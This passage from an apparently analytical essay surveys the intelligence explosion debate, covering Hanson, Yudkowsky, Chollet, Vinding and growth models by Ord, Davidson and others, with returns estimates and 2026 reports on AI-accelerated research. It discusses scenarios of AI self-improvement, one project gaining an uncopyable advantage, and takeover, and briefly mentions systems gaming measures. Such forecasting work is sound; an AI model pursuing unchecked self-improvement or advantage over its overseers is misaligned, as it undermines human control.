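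Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional. It covered whatever the next big innovation turned out to be, and he didn't claim that every candidate would have the same effect. He added that the two forecasts didn't yet obviously conflict, because neither man had claimed that a fully self-rewriting AI would come next. This is a fair defence, but the forecast becomes less useful as it becomes clearer what the next innovation will be, because evidence about that innovation is a better guide than an average over all the candidates.

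Hanson later said that people can describe any new thing as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, depending on which abstractions they emphasize. He noted that growth through one channel had opened further channels before, and asked how similar those cases were to an AI that gets smarter and can then change its architecture in more ways. Yudkowsky compared this to predicting how a bird will fly outside the atmosphere from how it flies inside it. He argued that if an abstraction isn't detailed enough to include the new feedback loop, extending its old trends is a weak response to someone who says the loop matters.

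That is a good answer to an argument from growth curves, but Hanson's point about thousands of small insights comes from how people build complicated things, and minds are complicated. If improving a mind also takes thousands of separate insights, an AI working on itself has the same long job as everyone else, though it may do it faster.

### Many small skills and few secrets

This is why Hanson cared about Lenat's Cyc project. Lenat and his colleague Guha wrote in 1993 that the bottleneck in AI was content, and that researchers could get only so far by adjusting architecture, implementation and representation. Hanson agreed that AI researchers had been too comfortable starting every project from scratch and should have worked together to build larger stores of shared knowledge.

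If ability comes mostly from accumulated facts and skills, it should grow slowly, because no single one adds much. The gains should also spread, because rivals can copy or license a store of knowledge, and nobody has a secret design that makes the store unnecessary. Hanson didn't expect Cyc to reach human-level ability soon, because it held only a small fraction of what people know.

Hanson made a more general version of the case in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). He imagined someone discovering a grand unified theory of "betterness" and using it to improve their health, wealth, work habits and the theory itself, until they were good enough at everything to conquer the world. This sounds silly because nobody thinks betterness is a single thing that a theory could explain. Hanson argued that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" in nearly the same way, to mean mental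 betterness. An intelligent thing has many useful abilities, and making it broadly smarter means improving many of them. Theories that help with this usually cover a narrow range, and he wanted clearer signs that a very general one exists before worrying about who finds it first.

Some of his readers thought the comparison was unfair. One replied that nothing could connect a better cup of tea with a better planet, whereas all kinds of intelligent behaviour might well depend on shared mechanisms, so improving those mechanisms would improve the behaviour generally. Another pointed out that a mind in a computer might not need a grand theory. It could add some neurons, check whether it ran mazes better, and keep the change if it did, without the thousands of years that each test takes in evolution.

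Yudkowsky had already offered evidence for shared mechanisms. He wrote that no training in rationality can turn an arbitrary person into Albert Einstein, so a few minor genetic quirks of brain design must matter more than all the self-help books of the twentieth century. Content matters too, since Einstein still needed other people's physics to work on, but the example suggests that a fairly small change in the thinker can make the same content far more productive.

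Hanson allowed one exception, which may matter more than he intended. Removing something that holds back many abilities at once can improve them all together, as when a drugged person sobers up. He had artificial restrictions in mind, but a shortage of memory or computing power also restricts nearly everything a program does, and its owner can fix that by buying more hardware. Broad improvement might then be fairly easy and require no new theory of intelligence.

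Hanson also expected AIs that could use Cyc's carefully structured knowledge to be feasible well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing, so he thought serious AI projects would import what Cyc had collected. One reader said Hanson couldn't take that for granted. Language models later learned from enormous quantities of ordinary writing, and their developers didn't need to start with Cyc.

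So Hanson was wrong about the route. He was less clearly wrong about content, because these models need a huge amount of it and seem to acquire many separate facts and skills. But they learn all of them, from poetry to programming, by one general method, which counts against his claim that very general ways to improve abilities are rare.

### What Hanson still expects

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson described the scenario he doubts, in which a single AI and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale and then find a big innovation in AI software architecture (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). In a research proposal on the website of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Hanson distinguished such a breakthrough from a relatively steady accumulation of software tools, and asked for three years to study that accumulation.

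*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which Hanson writes that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. At one doubling every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year. These gains would be slow only compared with Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours". Hanson mainly denies that one small project would capture them, because, as he also argued in 2008, single innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy.

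After the release of ChatGPT, Hanson returned to the subject in a podcast interview, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023). According to its summary, he argued that, given history, people should start with a very low probability of a sudden, self-improving superintelligence. He said that firms are already superintelligences of a kind, and that they improve only slowly. Firms are a better precedent than ploughs or computer mice, because a firm can reorganize itself, including the department that handles reorganizations. But a firm can't redesign its employees' brains or make a thousand copies of its best engineer overnight, so its slow progress may come from limits that an AI wouldn't share.

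The strongest recent evidence against Hanson comes from a single company, the AI developer Anthropic. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, describes a report on Anthropic by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's AI progress. If that is right, a loop of the UberTool kind has become strong enough to measure. But METR relied partly on data that aren't public, and a faster loop doesn't yet amount to a takeover. Hanson's forecast would fail if a company turned such a loop into an advantage its competitors couldn't copy.

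## The view that civilization is already a self-improving mind

Hanson called firms superintelligences of a kind. François Chollet said something similar about the whole of civilization in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the essay that Yudkowsky answered that December. (Yudkowsky's reply gives the title as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion".)

Chollet argues that people solve problems mostly with things outside their heads, such as books, mathematics, computers and other people. These have been improving for thousands of years, and each improvement has helped to produce the next, so the loop that people fear in AI is already running. Progress has been roughly linear rather than explosive because whenever one part of civilization improves, another becomes the bottleneck. In his view, brains were never much of a bottleneck in AI design, so a better brain made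 of silicon would be one more aid to thought, and civilization would go on improving AI at about the usual pace. An AI could not build a better one alone, "no more than any of us can".

Each of these claims could be true without the next. For example, even if most of our intelligence lies in civilization, human brains could still be the bottleneck, and faster brains would then speed everything up.

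### How much thinking happens outside the brain

Chollet's evidence is mostly about people who lack civilization's help. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would probably have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. Children who grow up in the wild can't pick up language even after they return to society. Chollet adds that people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world, as they would if brains were what mattered.

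In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky grants that no mind works without an environment, and says he knows of no major technical writer on his side who claimed otherwise. He thinks the wild children show little more than that. The visual cortex also develops badly in a child who never sees, but light doesn't contain the plan of the visual cortex. Evolution could rely on light because ancestral children always had it, and they always had other people around too. On high IQs, he replies that human brains barely differ, and that the smartest chimpanzees' inability to build rockets doesn't show that humans can't build them.

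His best evidence is the game of Go. Human knowledge of Go is the kind of external store Chollet has in mind, held in old game records, teachers and strong opponents. No human could rebuild it alone and then beat the professionals. DeepMind's program AlphaGo began with a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days, and surpassed what people had learned over centuries.

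So a good enough learner can do without the external store, at least in Go. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so AlphaGo Zero could generate as much experience as it needed. Nobody can generate the results of drug trials this way. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection by arguing that civilization also taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens". That's true, but it had to test its ideas on real crops and bridges, which takes time. The language models that later proved far more general than AlphaGo Zero went back to learning from what people had written, which supports Chollet's view.

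Chollet also objects to the idea of general intelligence. In AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says that the idea of an explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence. His essay appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers with a coin. Laplace's rule of succession says that after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

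(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of heads of 151/227, or about 0.67. A fixed estimate of 0.73 will do slightly better on a coin that really lands heads 73% of the time, but terribly on one that does so 7% of the time, while Laplace's rule soon adapts to either. A person is more general still, and will spot the pattern in heads, tails, tails repeated over and over, while Laplace's rule only settles on a probability of one third. In our universe, some sequences are more likely than others. If all were equally likely, none of this would help. Yudkowsky clearly has the better argument in this part of the exchange.

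He also questions how well a civilization combines the intelligence of its members. In the game "Kasparov versus the World", Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated on an online forum under the lead of four chess masters. The game shows that a thousand brains joined by slow conversation may be worth less than one slightly better brain, though it doesn't show a brain succeeding without civilization, because Kasparov had learned from other people's chess.

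Chollet is right that human ability depends heavily on what lies outside the brain. But all his evidence comes from human brains, so we can't infer from it how much outside help a different kind of learner would need, or how quickly it could absorb that help.

### Whether brains hold back AI research

Yudkowsky called it "a startling assertion" that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He imagined AI researchers running a thousand times faster in a virtual world, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might then be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would have to wait for their programs to run. He also guessed that making only the computers a thousand times faster would make progress at most five times faster.

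We can check what the first guess requires. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time and becomes a thousand times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1/((1 − s) + s/1000)

The project goes 50 times faster only if thinking takes up about 98% of the time. At 90%, it goes about 10 times faster, and at 50% only twice as fast. Researchers could do better than this by switching to smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky expected them to. Even a doubling would refute Chollet's premise as he worded it, since it would be a big change in the speed of AI research. But at 50%, improving the researchers further would never more than double the speed.

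Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* makes a more careful version of Chollet's point. Vinding doubts that software engineers are the main bottleneck, but adds that even if they were, they wouldn't be for long. With a million times as many agents writing software, hardware and energy would become the bottlenecks, and further progress would again depend on growing the whole economy. He concludes that whether intelligence can explode is effectively a question about whether the economy can.

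Yudkowsky answers that smart agents try to work around shortages and often succeed, which is why the world economy is still growing and didn't run out of wheat in 1200. He also asks why an AI that could design proteins to order would still need most of the economy, when it could build its own molecular machinery. Building that machinery would remove the bottleneck, but the argument assumes an AI already far beyond human science, and the dispute is about how quickly an AI could get that far.

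There is now some evidence on the early stages. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, mostly because AI helped write code. If that's even roughly right, a shortage of skilled human work was holding back AI progress. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report, redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public.

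The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, predicts that AI systems good at machine-learning research will make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. He argues that such research has clear measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, replied that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. If she is right, good judgment about what to measure would be the next bottleneck, and better thinking might relieve it.

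Expert opinion is mostly against Chollet here. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, though saying it could happen is a weaker claim than saying it is likely.

### What counts as self-improvement

Seven years before Chollet's essay, Ramez Naam described an existing self-improvement loop at Intel, which uses computers to design its chips. Faster chips allow better simulations and let the design software take over more of the work from hundreds of engineers, which helps Intel design still faster chips. Naam called companies like Intel self-improving superintelligences, but observed that they hadn't shown runaway growth. Google's revenue, staff and number of servers were all growing by smaller percentages than before, and Intel's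 growth had slowed too. He concluded that negative feedback tends to catch up with positive feedback.

Intel is a good example of a loop, but the slowdown Naam describes is mostly in the size of companies. A company's revenue can level off because it has run out of customers while its products keep improving quickly, and computing power did grow exponentially for decades. How much of that growth came from Intel's loop, and how much from ever larger spending on research, is a separate question that revenue can't answer. (In 2026 Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, put the loop in AI research at a fifth to a tenth of the strength it would need to sustain itself.)

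Chollet's examples include factories whose robots make better robots, armies that conquer the means to conquer more, and investors who use their profits to make more money. Yudkowsky objects that this stretches "self-improving" to cover any process with a positive feedback loop. The neutron chain reaction in a nuclear weapon is also such a loop, he notes, and it is dangerous. He calls Chollet's mistake "precedented, therefore harmless" and compares it to arguing that we could handle a supernova because we already handle hydrogen bombs.

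The complaint is fair. Chollet says that recursively self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice, but one of his examples is an investor, and an investor who reinvests at a fixed rate of return gets exponential growth, as in Yudkowsky's bond example.

In a 2017 post, Vinding rejects the distinction between tools and thinker, writing that he thinks "it's tools all the way down". In his account, RNA is a tool that built another tool, DNA, which built brain structures, which are also tools. He sees no sense in which cognitive abilities are anything else. He thinks people overrate the brain's part in human success, which also required hands, vocal cords and upright walking. He compares intelligence to a country's GDP, a single informative number that depends on countless things, and points out that nobody fears a city's GDP will suddenly explode when it reaches a certain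 level.

Philosophers who defend the extended mind thesis also blur the line between tools and thinkers, by counting some tools as parts of the mind. But neither calling the brain a tool nor calling some tools parts of the mind implies a forecast. Even if a brain is a tool, it designs other tools, and a machine that did this faster and could copy itself would still be a very unusual tool. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* starts from nearly the same premise as Vinding, that machines already do much of the work of designing machines and are gradually replacing the human part, and concludes that an intelligence explosion is already under way.

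AI developers also use the term in the wide sense. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* quotes a June 2025 essay in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saw a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" in current work, but said this wasn't the same as an AI rewriting its own code with complete autonomy.

### Is progress linear?

Chollet's argument depends most on the claim that civilization's loop has produced only linear progress, which he first defended five years before the essay. He wrote in *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) that the number of scientists had grown roughly tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, but that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while algorithms, in his judgment, were only a few times better. The first people in a field make the easy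 important discoveries, so later researchers have to work harder for less.

Chollet built a small model of this. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each, and each picks the set of discoveries with the greatest total impact that can be made within those points. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher scored 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet took the decline to be exponential.

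The researchers' scores fall more slowly than an exponential decline, which shrinks by the same factor every time. After a drop from 801 to 310, an exponential decline would give the third researcher about 120, but the third scored 246. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 are close to what we'd get if total impact grew as the square root of the number of researchers (801, 1,133 and 1,387). The set-up implies this rule for roughly the first third of the effort that the field can absorb. Under this rule, exponentially growing effort produces exponentially growing results at half the rate, so effort that doubles every 20 years would double the total impact every 40 years, until the field began to run out.

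The error carries over to his model of a self-improving AI. There, each discovery speeds up the AI's later research, but each is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. As in a loop with a gain below 1, the total is limited, so the AI's speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, and progress fades to nothing. With the square-root rule, the AI's rising speed cancels out the shrinking discoveries, and it keeps up steady progress on fixed resources. This is linear progress of the kind Chollet saw in science, but it isn't the stagnation he predicted. (He had no data for the model, and told readers to treat it as something they'd read on a random blog.)

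A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, reaches nearly linear growth by a different route. It considers the case where designing machines is like playing chess, with diminishing returns to computing power. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time T it is roughly proportional to T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. According to the post, such returns are very plausible for machine design, but nobody knows whether they hold.

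Yudkowsky answers the historical claim by pointing to world output, which has grown exponentially. This refutes Chollet's statement that such systems can't grow exponentially in practice, but not his claim about science, because output and the importance of discoveries are different things. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet cites work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated major discoveries, and says that the ratings stayed flat over time. Suppose each decade brings one discovery that experts rate equally highly, and each raises output by 30%. Total importance then grows linearly while output grows exponentially, which is consistent with both men's evidence.

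Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He again blames bureaucracy, which he doesn't expect to trouble a single unified agent. Whether an AI would escape the slowdown depends on what caused it. Some of the causes Chollet lists arise because researchers are human. They spend years learning what their predecessors knew, and lose time keeping up with one another. A machine could copy its knowledge directly, as Yudkowsky points out. Other causes lie in the subject matter. Researchers do the cheap experiments first, and a smarter physicist would still need an expensive accelerator. Yudkowsky also accepts that we may be running out of physics to discover, which reorganizing research would not fix.

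Chollet also suggested in the interview that science is something like a market, in which society adjusts its spending to keep progress at the linear rate it expects. This weakens his case. If so, the straight line reflects how much people chose to spend, and someone who spent much more could make faster progress. He called his view an intuition and said he wasn't trying to prove anything.

The theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two in a blog post on the essay. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely given individuals great influence, and that progress will come from using our tools to build better tools. But he thinks science has been accelerating because it uses its own results. Physicists run computer simulations, for instance, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. Siding with Yudkowsky, he also grants that simulating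 a large population of average humans at high speed would make discovery faster. Barak gives no measurements, and his examples show only that scientific results aid further science, which Chollet had never denied.

Mathematics may soon provide a clearer test, since it needs no accelerators. Chollet wrote in 2017 that it wasn't advancing much faster than in 1920. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists claims from one week in November 2026. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture five hours apart. If such proofs hold up, Chollet's remark will be out of date. Results could still level off once AI systems have solved the problems that suit them, as his model would predict.

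### Chollet's position since then

Chollet remains skeptical that more output means more progress. In May 2024, he said that using language models to generate a hundred times more papers would slow science down (quoted in Willison, 2024).

In the 2017 essay, he imagined civilization developing superhuman AI over centuries. He now predicts artificial general intelligence by about 2030, according to Summify's *ARC-AGI-3, Beyond Deep Learning & A New Approach To ML*, an automated summary of a March 2026 interview. His new laboratory, Ndea, is looking for a replacement for deep learning that finds the shortest program to explain the data. According to the summary, he also wants systems that can keep improving without human engineers in the loop.

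The summary records no change in Chollet's view of an intelligence explosion, and an AI that matched people in 2030 could improve slowly afterwards. He still gives outside knowledge a large role, since he expects general intelligence to consist of a small program working on a large knowledge base. But he thinks the program might take fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which would make it far easier to rewrite than a civilization.

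## The view that only the strength and speed of the loop matter

Some economists and forecasters think it makes little difference whether a self-improving mind is a new kind of thing, a question that matters to Yudkowsky, Hanson and Chollet. They treat a mind, a program and a chip factory alike. They write down how each round of improvement feeds the next, measure the feedback, and see whether improvement speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues did this roughly for today's AI laboratories. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI may differ from earlier loops, such as the one in chip design, in how much of the work on its successor it does itself. That is a quantity, so on this view a tool and a thinker differ only by degree.

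### From Jones's equation to the returns exponent

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lays out how to adapt it to AI. (Toby Ord is a researcher at Oxford University.) Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures crowding. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, the growth rate the same researchers can produce falls by 16% each time technology doubles.

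With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is below 1, so growth can't even stay exponential. Jones suggested that technology kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, grew exponentially too. (How far research productivity has really fallen is an empirical question.)

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. If C is the available computing power, research labour is L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting for L gives

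dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is again the growth law dA/dt = cA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the exponent rises from 0.75 to 1.35. It rises only because A now appears inside L, and ideas still get harder to find at the same rate as before.

That substitution formally represents improving the thinker. In Jones's version, better technology helps researchers through the term A^(1 − β) but doesn't directly add researchers. In the AI version, it does both. Yudkowsky's missing link becomes a single extra λ in the exponent. If β is larger than λ, r stays below 1 and the loop never explodes, even though the AI is improving itself.

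The equation is also the same however A affects L. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Better technology supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Kremer's equations reach infinity in a finite time, as those for a self-improving AI do, although they don't involve any change to the brain. A baby boom has the same effect in the mathematics as an efficient new AI, except that children take decades to become researchers.

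Many papers use the letter r for the ratio λ/β instead of the exponent. Both cross 1 where λ equals β, but they are different quantities. In the example above, the exponent is 1.35 and the ratio is 2.4. The ratio also doesn't determine the speed. A ratio of 2 could come from λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, for an exponent of 1.1, or from λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for an exponent of 1.5. Below, r always means the exponent.

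### Three exponents over two years

Let A start at 1, with c = 1 per year. The table shows how A grows under three values of r.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

At r = 1.5 the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², which has a vertical asymptote at two years. After six months, though, the highest and lowest curves are only 14% apart, so it would be hard to tell from noisy measurements which one a system was following.

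Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a version of this without calculus. In its example, one AI writes a paper a month. After two papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1, and all of them fit within 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

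Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to reach infinity. The model must stop being true before the date of the asymptote, because some limit it leaves out will have taken effect by then.

### Growth without an asymptote

In the model above, any growth faster than exponential has an asymptote. Ord shows that this results from using a power of A. If dA/dt = A log A instead, and A starts at about 2.7, it reaches 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two, and over 500 million after three. A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. This law could arise if there were A researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already favoured this form for the same reason. Ord considers it a narrow case so long as improvement is continuous.

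It stops being narrow once he takes account of the loop's generation time. In a differential equation, each improvement feeds back instantly, but developers may spend months training a new AI system. If dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in years, A has an asymptote after one year. If the AI can only feed its gains back once a year, A instead goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. Each trip round the loop adds a finite amount, and only finitely many trips fit into any stretch of time, so there can't be an asymptote, however much each trip adds.

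An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to approach zero fast enough for infinitely many trips around the loop to fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. He proves that a loop has an asymptote exactly when it meets this condition and A grows without bound. Adding 1 to A on each trip would be enough, so the gains don't have to get bigger.

Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist, described a loop of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they are improving, so that each doubling in chip speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, so chip speed approaches infinity as the four-year mark nears. But if designing and building a new chip always takes at least three months, the first four doublings take 3.75 years. After that, growth is only exponential, with chip speed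 doubling every three months, or increasing sixteenfold a year.

Ord thinks a floor like this is likely. He expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the generation time from human to machine timescales, then continue at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off as capability nears some limit. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, with some stress on "probably".

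His result is correct, but we can infer almost nothing about the next few years from whether a curve has an asymptote. Ord uses two loops to show how sharp the condition is. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. This loop has no asymptote, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds 1/n to A, and there is an asymptote. If A starts at 1 in both, then after four trips, or just over two years, it has passed 10^600 in the first loop and reached about 3 in the second. The second loop reaches its asymptote after roughly a century.

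In discussing danger, Ord similarly notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### More researchers or better ones

In the equation L = CA, L is the number of AI researchers. When A doubles, the same chips run twice as many of them, each as able as before. Ord notes that this models an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a "labour explosion", and not really an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since an AI could choose to make itself smarter instead whenever that worked better. He says that a model of growing intelligence is still missing.

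Yudkowsky's argument was about better minds. If more thinkers are a poor substitute for a better one, as Kasparov's game against the world suggests, the standard model leaves out the part of the process he expected to matter most, and a ratio below 1 in the model wouldn't refute him.

Modellers count labour partly because nobody knows what unit to measure intelligence in. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning, so the same progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in strength. Ord is also wary of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability. It could go to infinity just because an AI had stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if the AI still lacked creativity or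 the ability to keep learning.

### Published estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate the ratio λ/β from history, by asking how many times software efficiency doubled each time the cumulative research effort doubled. Eth and Davidson collect results from several fields, most of them from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks trends in AI:

| Field | Central estimate of the ratio |
|---|---|
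| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Logic-puzzle (Boolean satisfiability) solvers | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson trust the figure for image recognition most. After allowing for gains that these figures miss, they estimate that the ratio for AI software is between about 1 and 4. They lower this to between about 0.5 and 2 if computing power stops growing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of 1.25 from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls that study the most detailed to date but its evidence for explosive growth "not conclusive".

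The most explicit estimate is in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden. They begin with image recognition and adjust the ratio step by step:

| Adjustment | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count smarter models as well as cheaper ones | 2.8 |
| Add fine-tuning, prompting and the software around a model | 4 |
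| Stop the growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Stop the growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy ideas running out before full automation | 1.2 |

The final estimate has a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress would speed up. Counting only cheaper AI labour gives a value of about 1 to 2.

The 1.2 is uncertain because it depends on judgment calls, and Davidson and Houlden say that the specific numbers don't deserve much faith. In the second row, they estimate how many doublings in the number of AI researchers a smarter model is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 for each doubling in training efficiency, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give the experiments more weight and settle on 2. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, the final ratio would have been almost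 exactly 1.0. The fifth row depends on whether image-recognition efficiency doubled every 9 months, as Epoch AI found, or every 16, as OpenAI found by a method that holds performance fixed.

The historical data are weak too. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in for research effort, although their average ability may have changed. The image-recognition figures measure how cheaply developers could train a system, not how cheaply they could run one, which is what determines the size of an AI workforce. And computing power was growing quickly throughout, so some of the progress that these studies credit to researchers may have come from their being able to run more and larger experiments. (Davidson and Houlden assume that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of computing power, which is itself in dispute.)

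The models also apply the same λ to very large increases in labour. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 AIs that each think 30 times faster, which is 900 times as much labour. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that it's implausible that each doubling of researchers helps by the same proportion however many there already are. But it concludes that automated research would still probably produce an explosion.

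The median estimate looks much less dramatic when converted into the exponent r. Davidson and Houlden use λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, but they attribute only half of the research input to labour, which halves the effect of λ. So r = 1 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 1.05, and each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the one before. Their ratio also declines as software nears its physical limits, and falls below 1 a sixth of the way there.

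They still give roughly a 60% chance that AI would make at least three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make at least ten. Much of the predicted progress comes from the initial jump in speed. They assume that AI software has been doubling every three months and that full automation would make it improve eight times faster, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. Eth and Davidson give a similar example with a ratio of 0.7, which is below the threshold of 1. The first doubling takes one month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Over a period that short, the size of the jump can matter more than whether the ratio is above or below 1.

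Ord points out that measuring returns over a limited range can provide evidence about whether a loop will explode but can't confirm an explosion or rule one out, because the outcome depends on how returns behave all the way up. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but continuing that pattern would never produce an asymptote. He suggests that AI companies report their generation times, especially for the long first phase of training.

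### Whether the kind of loop drops out

If only strength and speed matter, software has no special status. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for the loop through better chip technology and 80% for the loop through producing more chips. The software loop is the most like rewriting a mind, but it is the least likely of the three to keep accelerating, which is the reverse of what Yudkowsky's ranking by depth would suggest. It can still be the first to matter, because it doesn't require building new factories.

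In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine such loops in one model, along with the money that higher output makes available for research. Growth explodes if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to an asymptote within six years. Given Ord's result about generation times, it is safer to read this as a forecast of very fast growth than as a date for the asymptote.

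But the loop's strength and speed depend heavily on what it improves. In Ord's examples, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, designing a better way to train a model takes months, and redesigning the software around a model takes seconds. Although the software loop is by far the fastest, Ord expects it to stall quickly if it runs alone, because an agent that keeps rewriting its surrounding software is still using the same model.

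## Did past changes in how optimization works speed up evolution and history?

If changing an optimizer matters more than changing its products, evolution and history should have sped up most when the optimizer changed. Hanson and Yudkowsky both looked for this pattern in 2008 and disagreed about what they found.

In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky says the speed of a search depends on how many good improvements lie near the current design, how many resources go into the search, and how efficiently the search uses those resources. Efficiency depends on how the optimizer is built, so it is the meta-level factor.

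Sex is again his clearest example of a meta-level change, but he doesn't count multicellular bodies. When cells with identical genes specialize, they open up a huge range of new designs, but selection works much as before. He calls cells "a matter of taste". A cell boundary makes a set of genes share the same fate, which mostly improves the designs evolution can reach, but he thinks anyone who counts sex should count cells too. DNA carries information more accurately and also opens up new designs, and he remarks that his abstractions are already breaking down here. Animal brains improved for hundreds of millions of years without changing how evolution works, because what a cat learns is lost when it dies. Human brains became a second optimizer because people pass on what they learn.

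The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made a similar list in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They looked for changes in how living things store and pass on information, and for units that once reproduced alone but later reproduced only as part of a larger whole.

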